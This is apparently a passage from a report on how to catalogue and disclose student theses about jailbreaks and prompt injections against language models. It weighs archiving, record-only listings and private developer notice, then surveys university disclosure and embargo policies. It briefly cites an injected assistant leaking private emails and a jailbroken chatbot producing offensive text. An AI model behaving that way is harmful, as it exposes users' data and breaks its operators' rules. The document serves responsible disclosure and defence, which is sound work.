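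A list with the full text of every thesis would be most useful for research. Reviewers could search the text, and the copies would remain available if a university changed its links or removed old files. But an attacker could search them too, perhaps for the name of a particular model. The team would also need permission to republish many of the theses, and its copies could stay online after a university had withdrawn the original.

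A list of records would give only each thesis's title, author, university, dates and a link, which is enough to count theses and include them in reviews. It would add little risk, because the theses are already public and Promptfoo's database provides much more information about attacks in arXiv papers. Leaving attack details out of the list gives limited protection, though, since anyone can follow the link. Labels showing which models each attack works on would help attackers most, but omitting them would also deprive defenders of useful information.

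The team could instead tell only the affected developers. This would give them a chance to fix a weakness before more people notice it, but reviewers would gain nothing. The warning would also come late, because anyone can already read a thesis by the time a harvester finds it. A single jailbreak may affect models from several companies, and developers can't fix copies of open-weight models that people have already downloaded. Developers probably also know about most of the attacks already.

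A public list of records, with private notice to developers in a few cases, seems the best compromise. If a thesis describes a new attack on a product in use and doesn't mention contact with the developer, the team could write to the developer and wait a fixed time before listing the thesis. It could still privately record the date it found the thesis.

### Disclosure and embargo rules for students

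Ideally, the developer hears about a flaw before the thesis goes online. The University of Twente says it is the first university with a policy for this. Under its *UT Policy for Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure in Research* (van der Ham, Continella and colleagues, 2023), students who find a security flaw while working on a thesis must tell their supervisor immediately. The supervisor then contacts the company, sends reminders after 21 and 60 days if necessary, and normally proposes publication after 90 days, though the two sides can agree on a later date.

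When the company has fixed the flaw or the deadline has passed, the supervisor can make the details public, tell only the people who use the product, or tell them first and the public later. The University of Twente's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure policy for research* requires supervisors to follow the procedure, but they can ask an ethics committee for advice. The committee keeps a confidential register of completed cases. If several companies are affected, the committee can help the supervisor get support from the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre.

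It isn't clear that the policy covers every jailbreak. Van der Ham and colleagues define vulnerabilities as technical flaws that let attackers "violate the confidentiality, integrity, or availability of ICT systems". A prompt injection that makes an assistant reveal private emails clearly qualifies, but a jailbreak that only gets a chatbot to write something offensive may not. Hartmans and Boeve both finished their projects at Twente after the policy took effect, so it would have applied to any vulnerabilities they found.

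The 90-day period can end after the student graduates. If a supervisor contacts a company on 1 June and the student graduates on 30 June, the period ends on 30 August. The university would have to keep the thesis offline for those two months to avoid publishing the flaw early.

Many universities allow this, but students may have to ask well in advance. University College Dublin accepts requests only before submission, normally three months before the expected date. The student must show that the thesis contains personal, security or commercially sensitive information, or material for a future publication. A student who finds a flaw in the last few weeks could easily miss that deadline. The University of Kansas' *Embargo Policy for Theses and Dissertations* sets a later deadline of graduation. Doctoral defences there are open to the public, but the examiners can discuss sensitive data in a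 closed session.

Some universities discourage embargoes. The University of Waikato's *Embargo* page lets students withhold theses temporarily for commercial or security reasons, but advises them to plan research they can publish. VU Amsterdam's *Embargo master's thesis SSC*, which covers social science students who do research within an organisation, recommends pseudonyms or other forms of anonymity instead of an embargo. A security student could similarly leave out the name of a vulnerable product, though readers might still recognise it and defenders would learn less.

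An embargo can also last much longer than a company needs to fix a flaw. The University of Vienna allows embargoes of up to five years. A jailbreak thesis that stayed private for that long would probably describe models that few people still used.
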